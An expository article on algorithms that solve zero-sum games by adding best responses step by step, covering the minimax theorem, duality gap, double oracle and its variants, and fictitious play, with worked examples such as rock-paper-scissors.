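# Solving zero-sum games by adding strategies step by step, and how this compares with boosting and adversarial training

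## Zero-sum games, mixed strategies and best responses

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Examples include two-player poker and the contest between police placing checkpoints and an attacker choosing a road. Statisticians treat the choice of a decision rule under uncertainty in the same way, with an imagined opponent who picks the state of the world. In many of these games, a player does best by choosing at random among several strategies, with carefully set probabilities. Finding the probabilities is routine when the player can list all the strategies. When the list is too long, the player can build the mixture step by step. At each step, the player finds the opposing strategy that hurts the current mixture most, finds a counter to it, adds both, and resets the probabilities.

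Game theorists have used versions of this procedure since G. W. Brown proposed one in 1949, and some machine learning methods closely resemble it. Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each trained with extra weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Adversarial training trains a classifier on inputs altered to fool it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of one network that produces data, such as images, and another that learns to tell it from real data. Whether the theorems about games also hold for these methods depends on details that require some definitions.

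### Payoffs and mixtures

Write the game as a matrix M. Each row is a pure strategy of one player, meaning one definite choice such as a single decision rule, and each column is a pure strategy of the other. The entry Mᵢⱼ is what the column player pays the row player when row i meets column j, so the row player wants a large number and the column player a small one. Rock-paper-scissors, the opening example of Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, has this matrix when a win is worth +1 and a loss −1:

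| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Anyone who had to announce a pure strategy here would lose. The remedy is a mixed strategy, or mixture: a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one each time. The opponent may know the distribution but does not know the draw. If the row player uses the mixture x and the column player the mixture y, the expected payoff is

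xᵀMy = ∑ᵢⱼ xᵢ Mᵢⱼ yⱼ.

The support of a mixture is the set of pure strategies it uses with positive probability. Playing rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each earns 0 on average against any strategy. Suppose a player drops scissors from the support and plays rock and paper with probability 1/2 each. An opponent who knows this will play paper, which wins half the time and draws half the time, so the player's expected payoff falls to −1/2.

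The scale of the payoffs can be chosen for convenience, because adding a constant to every entry, or multiplying every entry by a positive number, does not change the optimal mixtures. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) write the same game as a table of losses between 0 and 1, in which a draw is a loss of 1/2.

### Two rules and two states

Suppose a statistician has two decision rules, A and B, and the world is in one of two states. The risk of a rule in a state is its expected loss there:

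| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rule B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

(The statistician wants small numbers, so these are payoffs with the sign reversed.) Rule A's risk can reach 0.5, while rule B's is at most 0.4, so B is the better single rule in the worst case. If the statistician plays A with probability p and B otherwise, the risk is 0.4 − 0.3p in state 1 and 0.2 + 0.3p in state 2. As p grows, the first falls and the second rises, so the worst case is smallest at p = 1/3, where both equal 0.3. Mixing lowers the worst-case risk from 0.4 to 0.3 because A and B do badly in different states.

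No other mixture has a worst-case risk below 0.3. Suppose each state has probability 1/2. Rule A then has average risk (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, and rule B has (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3, so every mixture of the two also averages 0.3. A mixture's worst-case risk is the larger of its risks in the two states, which is never below their average. The distribution (1/2, 1/2), which statisticians would call a least favourable prior, is a mixed strategy for the imagined opponent.

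This guarantee can raise the average risk. If state 1 holds nine times in ten, rule A alone has an average risk of 0.14, less than half that of the cautious mixture. Schapire and Roeder (2019) make the general point in the lecture notes *COS 511* that the classical advice assumes an extremely clever opponent who wants only to inflict the greatest loss, which may be unrealistic.

### The minimax theorem

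In the example the statistician's mixture guaranteed a risk of at most 0.3, and the opponent's mixture guaranteed at least 0.3. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet. For every finite matrix M,

max_x min_y xᵀMy = min_y max_x xᵀMy = v.

On the left, the row player commits to a mixture and the column player replies knowing it. On the right, the column player commits first. Replying to a known mixture can never hurt, but by the theorem it gives no advantage when both players may mix. The number v is the value of the game, the payoff each player can guarantee by playing an optimal mixture. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0.

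A pair of optimal mixed strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other does not. Roughgarden shows that a zero-sum game has no other equilibria. All the equilibria give the same payoff, so a player does not need to guess which one the opponent has in mind.

Computing an optimal mixture relies on a simple fact about replies. A best response is a pure strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent mixture. Nobody needs a mixed reply, because its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and cannot beat the best of them. The condition "whatever the column player does" thus shrinks to one inequality per column, and the row player's problem becomes:

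maximise v subject to ∑ᵢ xᵢ Mᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j, with xᵢ ≥ 0 and ∑ᵢ xᵢ = 1.

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Algorithms can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, so anyone who can write down the matrix and hold it in memory can solve the game.

The column player's problem is the dual of this program, and the minimax theorem follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, by which the two programs have the same optimal value. When George Dantzig described linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann conjectured that the two theorems were equivalent, and textbooks have often repeated it. von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, disagrees about the standard argument. Dantzig's derivation of duality from the minimax theorem needs an extra assumption, which looks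 like a technicality but is strong enough to yield duality more or less directly. Ilan Adler repaired the proof in 2013, and von Stengel gives a shorter repair. (Freund and Schapire reach the minimax theorem without linear programming, from a bound on regret.)

### Duality gap and regret

An algorithm that works in steps needs a measure of how far it still has to go. The duality gap, also known as exploitability, is

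gap(x, y) = max_i (My)ᵢ − min_j (xᵀM)ⱼ.

The first term is what the row player would earn by playing a best response to y, and the second is what the row player would earn if the column player played a best response to x. The current payoff xᵀMy lies between them, so the gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. It is zero exactly at equilibrium. If both players of rock-paper-scissors mix rock and paper equally, each could gain 1/2 by switching to paper, and the gap is 1. The value of the game, v, also lies between the two terms, so two best responses are enough to bound the error of a solution even when v is unknown.

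Papers differ slightly on what counts as an approximate equilibrium. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*, require a gap of at most ε. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, require that neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, which allows a gap of up to 2ε. This factor of two rarely matters, but it can make stated bounds look further apart than they are.

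Regret is a measure for repeated play. If the players use mixtures x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T over T rounds, the row player's regret is

max_i ∑ₜ (Myₜ)ᵢ − ∑ₜ xₜᵀMyₜ,

the amount by which the best single strategy in hindsight would have outdone what the player actually earned. Against an opponent who plays rock ten times running, the uniform mixture earns 0 on average while paper would have earned 10, so the regret is 10. The mixture was optimal in the sense of the minimax theorem and still left all of that on the table. The two measures are related: if each player averages their own mixtures over the T rounds, the duality gap of the two averages equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by T.

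### When nobody can write the matrix down

The linear program has a variable for every row and a constraint for every column. Solvers can now handle very large linear programs. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved one with 13.6 billion variables in about half an hour on 76 graphics processors. But its constraint matrix was sparse, with 40.8 billion nonzero entries, or about three per variable. A payoff matrix is usually dense, so with a million strategies on each side it has about 10¹² nonzero entries, roughly 25 times as many.

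Better hardware may well close a gap of that size, but it will not help with games whose strategies are combinations of smaller choices. In *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) consider a defender who puts checkpoints on roads and an attacker who picks a route. On a network of only 20 junctions, each joined to every other, the defender can place five checkpoints in about 2 billion ways, and the attacker has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes. Approximate methods that avoid the linear program have the same problem if they work with the products My and xᵀM, because each product contains a payoff for every pure strategy of one player. Karmarkar and colleagues have cut the number of such products needed for a gap of ε from roughly 1/ε, the best known since 2004, to roughly 1/ε^(8/9), but each product is still just as large.

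Finding a best response can be far easier than listing every pure strategy. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) gives an example in which someone hides an object in one of n boxes and a searcher opens boxes until the object turns up. Opening box i costs cᵢ. The searcher's pure strategies are the n! possible search orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty boxes. If the object is in box i with probability xᵢ, opening the boxes in decreasing order of xᵢ/cᵢ minimises the expected cost, so the searcher can find a best response by sorting n ratios. The rule comes from comparing two boxes, a and b, that are next to each other in the order. Opening a first wastes cₐ if the object is in b, and opening b first wastes the cost of b if the object is in a. The order with the smaller expected waste puts the box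 with the higher ratio first.

A best-response oracle is a subroutine that returns a best response without listing all strategies. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) describes a game in which an adversary hides sensors in a building and a robot must cross it unseen. Once the adversary's mixed strategy is fixed, each cell of the map has an expected cost, and the robot's best response is a shortest path, which standard algorithms find quickly. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, a method that uses these best responses took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for a general linear-programming solver.

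A game may not have a fast oracle. Hellerstein and colleagues knew of none for their search game with two hidden objects. Jain and colleagues prove that both players' best-response problems in the checkpoint game are NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast on every instance), though their oracles worked on road maps of southern Mumbai. However, *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) describes patrolling games in which the equilibrium is easy to compute even though the defender's best response is NP-hard. An imperfect oracle can also be useful. If its replies are always within a factor α of the best, Hellerstein and colleagues can compute mixtures for both players whose guarantees are within the same factor of the game's value.

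### Respond, add, reweight

With oracles in hand, the step-by-step procedure keeps a short list of strategies for each player and repeats three operations:

1. Respond: fix a mixture for the opponent and find a best response to it.
2. Add: put that response on the player's list, if it is new.
3. Reweight: set new probabilities on the listed strategies.

The restricted game is the game in which both players may use only the strategies added so far. Its matrix is small, but its solution can be badly wrong for the full game. For example, if the list of states in the statistician's problem contained only state 1, rule A would seem to have a worst-case risk of only 0.1. The opponent's next response would add state 2 and raise that risk to 0.5.

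Ideally, the lists stay short. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds often suffice in practice, even for games far too large to enumerate. They also describe a game where short lists are not enough for an exact equilibrium. One player writes down a string of k binary digits, and the other wins by guessing it. Every exact equilibrium spreads its probability over a number of strings that grows exponentially in k.

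Algorithms of this family differ in which opponent mixture a player responds to and how the weights are set. The double oracle algorithm solves the restricted game exactly, takes the weights from the solution, and has each player respond to the other's mixture in that solution. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, and a strategy's weight is the share of rounds in which the player chose it. Multiplicative weights, in the form that Freund and Schapire use to solve games, treats the two players differently. One player keeps a weight on each of their strategies, which must therefore be few enough to list, and after each round shrinks the weights of those that did badly. The other player responds only to the latest mixture.

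## Adding a best response for each player in turn: the double oracle algorithm

McMahan and colleagues devised the double oracle algorithm for their game between a robot and hidden sensors. Each player's list of strategies can start with a single arbitrary one. In the simultaneous form, which is the one they published, every round has three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game with a linear program. The solution consists of a mixture x over the listed rows, a mixture y over the listed columns, and the restricted game's value w.
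2. Search the full game for a row that is a best response to y and a column that is a best response to x.
3. If both are already on the lists, stop and return x and y. Otherwise add whatever is new and start the next round.

In the alternating form only one player responds in each round, and the algorithm solves the restricted game again before the other player's turn. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014), in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, also consider giving the next turn to the player with the looser bound on the value. Whatever the order, the algorithm may stop only when neither player can improve on the same restricted game. (Some later relatives, such as online double oracle and the method in *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026), keep the growing lists but set the probabilities by multiplicative weights.)

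### Bounds on the value, and why the algorithm stops

Each best response gives a bound on v, the value of the full game. Suppose the best row against y earns U. By playing y, the column player holds the row player to at most U, so v ≤ U. Similarly, if the best column against x holds the row player to L, then x guarantees the row player at least L, so v ≥ L. The difference U − L is the duality gap of x and y. Bounds from earlier rounds remain valid, so v lies between the highest L and the lowest U found so far, and this interval never widens.

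In a game with m rows and n columns, the algorithm reaches an exact equilibrium within m + n rounds. Since x and y are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no listed row earns more than w against y. If the best row in the full game is already listed, then U = w. By the same argument, L = w if the best column is listed. When both are listed, U = L = w, the gap is zero, and x and y are an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, the algorithm adds at least one missing row or column, and there are fewer than m + n to add.

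This bound is nearly useless for predicting running time. In the checkpoint game on 20 junctions, m + n is more than 10¹⁸. McMahan and colleagues also acknowledge that an algorithm that added every strategy would be slower than solving the full linear program once. Double oracle is worth using only because it usually stops long before it has added them all.

### Rock-paper-scissors, one response at a time

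Suppose Row starts with Rock, Column starts with an empty list, and the players take turns. Payoffs are to Row, as before.

| Row's list | Column's list | Restricted value | Who responds, and to what | Best response and payoff | Bounds on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | (empty) | – | Column, to Rock | Paper, −1 | [−1, 1] |
| Rock | Paper | −1 | Row, to Paper | Scissors, +1 | [−1, 1] |
| Rock, Scissors | Paper | 1 | Column, to Scissors | Rock, −1 | [−1, 1] |
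| Rock, Scissors | Paper, Rock | −1/3 | Row, to ⅔ Rock and ⅓ Paper | Paper, 2/3 | [−1, 2/3] |
| Rock, Scissors, Paper | Paper, Rock | 1/3 | Column, to ⅔ Paper and ⅓ Scissors | Scissors, −2/3 | [−2/3, 2/3] |
| all three | all three | 0 | each, to the uniform mixture | anything, 0 | [0, 0] |

The upper bound of 1 in the top row is just the largest payoff in the game. The fourth row is the first with a mixed strategy. If Column plays Rock with probability 2/3 and Paper with probability 1/3, then Rock and Scissors, the two strategies on Row's list, each earn Row −1/3 on average, so the restricted game looks like a losing one for Row. But Paper, which is not yet on Row's list, earns 2/3 against this mixture.

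Adding a strategy can only help the player who adds it, so the restricted value moves back and forth across the true value, from −1 to 1, −1/3, 1/3 and finally 0. The bounds never loosen. If both players instead started from Rock and added strategies simultaneously, both would add Paper and then Scissors, and the bounds would stay at [−1, 1] until the lists held all three strategies.

Double oracle saves nothing here, because the only equilibrium uses every strategy.

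### The one-sided version: cutting planes and column generation

Suppose there are few enough rows to list but too many columns. The row player's linear program then has few variables but an inequality for every column. We can leave out almost all of these inequalities, solve the smaller program, and use the oracle to find the column that gives the row player's solution x the lowest payoff. That column's inequality is the one x violates most. Adding it cuts off the current solution, which is why this is called a "cutting-plane method".

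In the dual program, which finds the column player's mixture, the same column adds a variable instead of an inequality. Adding variables in this way is called column generation, a standard technique for linear programs with too many variables to write down. The two programs don't have to be solved separately, because a solver that finds x also returns the dual variables, which are the probabilities in y. LPBoost applies the same procedure to boosting.

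Before developing double oracle, McMahan and colleagues applied Benders decomposition, a method of this kind from 1962, to the robot's game. Their linear program included every sensor placement from the start and generated only the robot's paths. The new part of double oracle was the second oracle, since Koller and Megiddo, as Bošanský and colleagues note, had already solved sequential games in 1992 by adding one player's strategies as constraints.

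In the one-sided version, each new inequality shrinks the set of feasible solutions, so w never rises, and it is always an upper bound on v. In double oracle, both lists grow, so the program gains variables as well as inequalities, and w can rise or fall.

### The robot experiment

McMahan and colleagues tested both versions on a map of a university hall, with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles, where robots were to play laser tag. They divided the map into cells and charged the robot for distance and, more heavily, for crossing a cell that a sensor could see. The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The adversary's oracle simply evaluated every sensor placement. Finer divisions of the same map gave larger games:

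| Cells | Sensor placements | Full linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

The largest speedups somewhat overstate the algorithm's advantage. The solver was running low on memory on the middle three games in the table, and the double oracle times leave out the overhead of calling the solver. Double oracle was still about 30 times faster on the smallest game, where memory was not a problem.

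The number of rounds hardly depends on the number of cells, although a finer map has vastly more paths. The equilibria concentrate on a few strategies. In one solution, four of the 32 sensor placements carried 99% of the adversary's probability. Double oracle also beat the one-sided version on every map, even with its crude oracle for the adversary, mostly because it had to store fewer sensor placements. On the finest map, the costs for 32 placements alone took up about 236 megabytes, nearly half the computer's memory.

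More recent work on routes has found similarly low numbers of rounds. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) studies a vehicle that must cross a road network while an opponent with a limited budget attacks road segments. The vehicle's best response is again a shortest path. Finding the opponent's best response means solving a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but dynamic programming handles the instances that arise. On a map of part of eastern Ukraine with 18,110 road segments, the algorithm reduced the gap to 0.1 in 19 rounds and 1.24 seconds for the smallest budget, and in 49 rounds and 2.67 seconds for the largest.

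### Approximate best responses

The algorithm can still make progress with an inexact oracle. No listed row earns more than w against y, so any row that does must be new to the list. The algorithm can therefore use a fast heuristic to find such a row, and the limit of m + n rounds still holds. It needs an exact search only when the heuristic fails, to determine whether it can stop.

The bounds are more sensitive to an inexact oracle. If a heuristic finds a row that earns u against y, the best row may earn more, so u may not be an upper bound on v. If the oracle's replies are always within ε of the best, then u + ε is an upper bound. *XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) shows, for a variant of the algorithm, that when replies accurate to within ε₁ gain at most ε₂ against the current mixtures, no reply can gain more than ε₁ + ε₂.

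If an oracle's accuracy is unknown, the guarantee no longer holds, and the computed gap may be far too small. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) therefore claims only an "approximate empirical equilibrium" for a run in which one oracle was approximate. Policy space response oracles (PSRO), a version of double oracle that trains its responses by reinforcement learning, also lacks the guarantee.

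### Why the gap can rise, and anytime double oracle

In a large game one usually stops before the lists are complete, so the quality of the intermediate mixtures matters. Unfortunately they can get worse. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an example with three strategies per player. The following payoffs produce the numbers they report:

| | A | B | C |
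|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with A. Each could gain 1 by switching to B, so the gap is 2. After both add B, the restricted game contains only A and B. B beats A, so the solution is for both to always play B. But C beats B by 2, so the gap is now 4. The players could not have predicted this rise from the restricted game, because C was on neither list. One round later both players have C, and the gap falls to zero. In larger games of this type the gap can rise much further before it falls, and McAleer, Wang and colleagues observed such rises in experiments.

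A simple precaution is for each player to keep whichever of their past mixtures had the best guarantee. The gap between the two kept mixtures can then never rise. In the example, it would stay at 2 in the second round.

Anytime double oracle does better because it looks for the best mixture the list allows, instead of the best one tried so far. For each player, it solves a restricted game in which that player may use only the listed strategies while the opponent may use any strategy. With A and B on the list, the safest mixture is A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. This mixture beats A and loses 2/3 on average to both B and C, so the gap is 4/3, down from 2. The gap never rises, because a longer list still allows every mixture that the shorter one did, so the best guarantee available from it cannot be lower.

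However, one player in each of these games still has every strategy from the full game, so solving it takes an inner loop of best responses. This loop can use cutting planes or, as McAleer, Wang and colleagues propose, a regret-minimising rule that plays against best responses. One round of anytime double oracle can therefore take as much computation as many rounds of the ordinary algorithm. In their experiments on random games and on Leduc poker, a miniature poker game common in research, it reached far lower gaps for the same number of rounds. But the proven limit on its number of rounds is still the number of pure strategies.

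### A game in which the algorithm tries every number

Bošanský and colleagues called the expected number of rounds an open problem in 2014, and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) still describes a bound for general games as hard to obtain. For the worst case, Zhang and Sandholm prove a clear and discouraging result using what they call the bigger-number game.

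Each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Equal numbers are a draw. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. A player who picks n − 1 never loses, so both players should pick it. An equilibrium in which each player uses only one strategy looks like the ideal case for double oracle.

Suppose both players start with 0. The best response is 1, which wins the bonus. With 0 and 1 on both lists, the restricted equilibrium is for both to play 1, and the best response to that is 2. In general, if M is the highest number on the lists, M + 1 earns 2 against it, while every larger number earns only 1. The lists therefore grow by one number per round, and the algorithm finds the solution only after adding every smaller number. Stopping early doesn't help, because until the last number is on the lists, each player could gain 2 by switching.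 The gap is therefore 4, the largest possible in this game.

The bound becomes exponential when the players write their numbers as k binary digits, one digit at a time and without seeing the opponent's digits. Then n = 2ᵏ, but the number of states needed to describe the game grows only in proportion to k. Zhang and Sandholm show that from random starting numbers the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to 2ᵏ, which is on the order of a billion for k = 30. The string-guessing game is much easier to solve approximately. Double oracle gets within ε of equilibrium in about 1/ε rounds, even though an exact solution takes exponentially many.

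How much the result depends on bad luck varies from game to game. Zhang and Sandholm have three zero-sum games in which a small equilibrium exists and the algorithm still needs exponentially many rounds:

| Game | Starting strategies | Ties between restricted equilibria | Ties between best responses | Bound covers errors up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger number | random | do not arise | do not arise | a constant |
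| Bigger number, no bonus | random | do not arise | worst choice | a constant |
| One of k situations | worst choice | worst choice | worst choice | 2/k |

Without the bonus, every number above M is an equally good response to M. The climb is slow only if the oracle always returns M + 1. An oracle that returned a random number above M would skip half of the remaining numbers on average, so the climb would be short.

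In the last game, chance picks one of k situations, both players see which one, and each plays 0 or 1. One situation is matching pennies, in which the row player wins if the choices match. In all the others, the row player can guarantee a win by playing 1. With the worst possible start and the worst choice at every tie, double oracle takes at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds. During those rounds, however, neither player can gain more than 2/k by changing strategy. With k = 30 and payoffs of ±1, this error is less than 0.07, which many users would accept and stop at the beginning.

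The long run in this example is also easy to avoid. Many of the additions that prolong it do not improve the player's payoff at all, so they can be excluded by accepting only responses that gain some minimum amount. This rule does not help in the bigger-number game, where every addition gains 2. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether it guarantees a polynomial number of rounds for zero-sum games that unfold as a tree, such as the game of k situations.

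These games are untypical, but they rule out any general promise of speed.

### Adding actions instead of whole plans

In a sequential game such as poker, a pure strategy specifies an action for every information state, which is everything the player has seen up to a given decision. With A actions in each of k information states, a player has Aᵏ pure strategies, and double oracle adds them one at a time.

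McAleer, Lanier and colleagues illustrate the waste with two copies of rock-paper-scissors. One player chooses which copy to play, both see the choice, and then they play it. A pure strategy for the other player consists of one action for each copy, so that player has nine pure strategies. In 122 of 150 runs from random starts, double oracle added all nine, although each copy has only three actions.

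Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) is a variant that adds individual actions to the restricted game instead of whole plans. In each information state, the restricted game allows every action that an earlier best response used there, and players can choose a different mixture of these actions in each state. A response that beats the current mixture must use an action that the restricted game does not yet allow. Every round except the last therefore adds at least one action, so the number of rounds grows at most linearly with the number of information states. In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than the plan-based algorithm was after 150.

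The older sequence-form double oracle of Bošanský and colleagues adds sequences of a player's own actions, so the restricted game may end at a point where the full game continues. The algorithm gives each player a default action for such points and assigns each point a temporary value, which is the outcome if the player to move follows the default while the opponent plays a best response. The convergence proof depends on the fact that this value never exceeds what the player to move can achieve.

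Both variants need at most polynomially many rounds in the size of the game tree. This is consistent with the exponential lower bounds because the bigger-number game has a short description but a tree that is exponentially large in k, so a bound polynomial in the tree's size is still exponential in k. When the tree is small enough to handle, a linear program of similar size can also solve the game directly. The variants save time and memory when the equilibrium needs few of the available actions, but their restricted games can be harder to solve than a small matrix of plans.

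### Continuous strategy sets

If players choose strategies from a continuous range, such as the possible divisions of forces or settings of a dial, the lists can never include every strategy, so counting strategies can't prove that the algorithm converges. In *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) use a different argument to prove convergence when each player's set of strategies is closed and bounded and the payoff is continuous.

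If the algorithm keeps adding best responses from a bounded set, a new response must eventually lie very close to one already on the list. By continuity, its payoff can then be only slightly higher than that of the earlier response. The duality gap therefore tends to zero, though not steadily. For any tolerance ε > 0, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, with mixtures of finitely many strategies.

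Adam and colleagues prove that some subsequence of the mixtures converges, and that the limit of every convergent subsequence is an equilibrium. The full sequence need not converge. Suppose one player has two identical copies of every strategy. The oracle may return a strategy from one copy in odd rounds and from the other in even rounds, and the mixtures can then keep shifting between the copies forever.

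One of their test games has payoff 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y, with x and y between −1 and 1. In equilibrium, the row player always chooses x = 0.2 and the column player chooses y = 1 with probability 0.78 and y = −1 otherwise, which gives the game a value of −0.48. Double oracle approached this value much faster than fictitious play did. But the theorem gives no convergence rate, which Adam and colleagues leave as an open problem. The theorem also assumes closed and bounded strategy sets. Štraitová (2026) points out in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Games with Non-compact Strategy Sets* that without this assumption an equilibrium may not exist.

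### Warm starts and certified stopping

Adam and colleagues also found that the starting lists can greatly affect how quickly the algorithm converges. In a game where two commanders divide their forces among three battlefields, it converged much faster from three well-chosen allocations than from a random one. Someone who solves many similar games could use the earlier games to learn good starting lists for later ones.

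*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for inspection games in which the available actions stay the same while costs and target values change. It records which actions mattered when double oracle solved past games, and trains a model to rank actions for a new one. The 50 top-ranked actions for each player form the starting lists. The ordinary algorithm then runs from these lists and accepts a solution only if the duality gap, divided by the scale of the payoffs, is at most 0.05. A poor prediction can slow the algorithm, but it cannot make it accept a bad solution, because the bounds hold for any starting lists.

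In the largest test, each player chose 3 of 40 targets, which gives 9,880 actions per player. With at most three rounds of additions, the learned lists led to an accepted solution in 90.7% of games, compared with 52.7% for lists of the same size from a hand-written heuristic. With up to ten rounds, the learned version solved every game and needed 4.4 best-response searches on average, compared with 9.3 for the heuristic. Preparing the training data and the model took about five minutes, so the method saves time only when there are many games to solve. The games were also synthetic and small enough to find best responses by exhaustive search, so the experiment provides little evidence about games where the oracle is slow.

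In smaller games, Wang and colleagues also tried a test that takes less computation, checking only the attacker's best response. It wrongly accepted 36% of solutions with a simple ranking model and 9% with a better one. The attacker's best response shows how much the defender's mixture can lose, but the defender's best response is needed to tell whether another mixture could have lost less.

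## Best responses to the average of past play: fictitious play

Double oracle solves a linear program in every round. Fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1949, uses simple averaging instead. Each player starts with any pure strategy and in every later round plays a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Each player acts as if the opponent drew from one fixed mixture every time, and estimates that mixture from the record. The output is the pair of averages. (Statisticians have used the procedure to compute minimax-regret treatment rules, and Fictitious GAN applies it to GAN training.)

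Let xₜ and yₜ be the averages after t rounds, i the best row against yₜ and j the best column against xₜ. Then

xₜ₊₁ = t/(t+1) · xₜ + 1/(t+1) · eᵢ and yₜ₊₁ = t/(t+1) · yₜ + 1/(t+1) · eⱼ,

where eᵢ and eⱼ put all their probability on row i and column j. Fictitious play therefore builds a mixture in the same way as double oracle, except that the weights follow a fixed schedule. The new best response gets weight 1/(t+1), and every old weight shrinks by the factor t/(t+1).

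A player who can list their strategies needs to store only the total payoff each one would have earned against the opponent's past play. The best response is the strategy with the highest total. A drawback of the fixed schedule is that no strategy ever leaves the mixture. A poor first choice still has weight 1/100 after 100 rounds, whereas a linear program can set its probability to zero at once.

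In the modern version both players respond at the same time, but Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the players take turns in Brown's own version.

### Rock-paper-scissors in ever longer runs

Suppose both players start with Rock and break ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. The game is symmetric, so they make the same choice in every round. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact pattern, which begins as follows:

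| Rounds | Both players play | Scores afterwards (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Average mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2–4 | Paper | −3, 1, 2 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 1 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 2, −4, 2 | 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 2, 3, −5 | 8/16, 3/16, 5/16 | 0.38 |
| 17–25 | Paper | −7, 3, 4 | 8/25, 12/25, 5/25 | 0.32 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 4, −8, 4 | 8/36, 12/36, 16/36 | 0.22 |

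In a symmetric game like this one, the gap is twice the highest score divided by the number of rounds.

While both players repeat Rock, Rock's score stays the same because Rock draws with itself. Paper's score rises by 1 per round and Scissors' score falls by 1. After round 9, Rock has 2 and Paper has −4, so Paper takes seven rounds to overtake Rock. Scissors falls to −5 in those seven rounds, so it takes longer to overtake Paper, and the Paper run lasts nine rounds.

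The first K runs take K² rounds, because 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2K − 1) = K². The highest score rises only when the players switch, and by at most 1 each time, so after t rounds it has grown in proportion to K, or about √t. Dividing by t gives a gap of about 4/(3√t). Reaching a gap of 0.01 therefore takes nearly 18,000 rounds, while double oracle finds an exact solution to the same game once it has added all three strategies. The gap in fictitious play also rises at times, such as from 2/3 after round 3 to 1 after round 4.

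Tie-breaking makes a large difference here. If the players switch as soon as the next strategy draws level, instead of waiting until it leads, the highest score stays at 1, every run from the third onwards lasts three rounds, and the gap is 2/t. The gap therefore reaches 0.01 after only 200 rounds. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves that a fixed tie-breaking rule can keep the players' total regret constant in this game.

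### Robinson's convergence proof

Fictitious play's convergence is not obvious, because its rule, which researchers in online learning call "follow the leader", does not guarantee low regret against an arbitrary opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the rule can predict each move and win every round. The follower then loses T points in T rounds, while the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned at least 0, so the regret is at least T. Any convergence proof therefore has to use the fact that the opponent follows the same rule.

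Julia Robinson found such a proof in 1951, in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. The proof is by induction on the number of strategies. Let R be the sum of the two players' regrets, which equals t times the duality gap. We want to show that for any ε > 0, R eventually stays below εt. Divide play into blocks of L rounds, where L is large but fixed.

If at least one strategy is never a best response during a block, the players play that block as if the game did not contain it. By the induction hypothesis, fictitious play converges in the smaller game, so if L is large enough, R rises by at most εL/2 in such a block.

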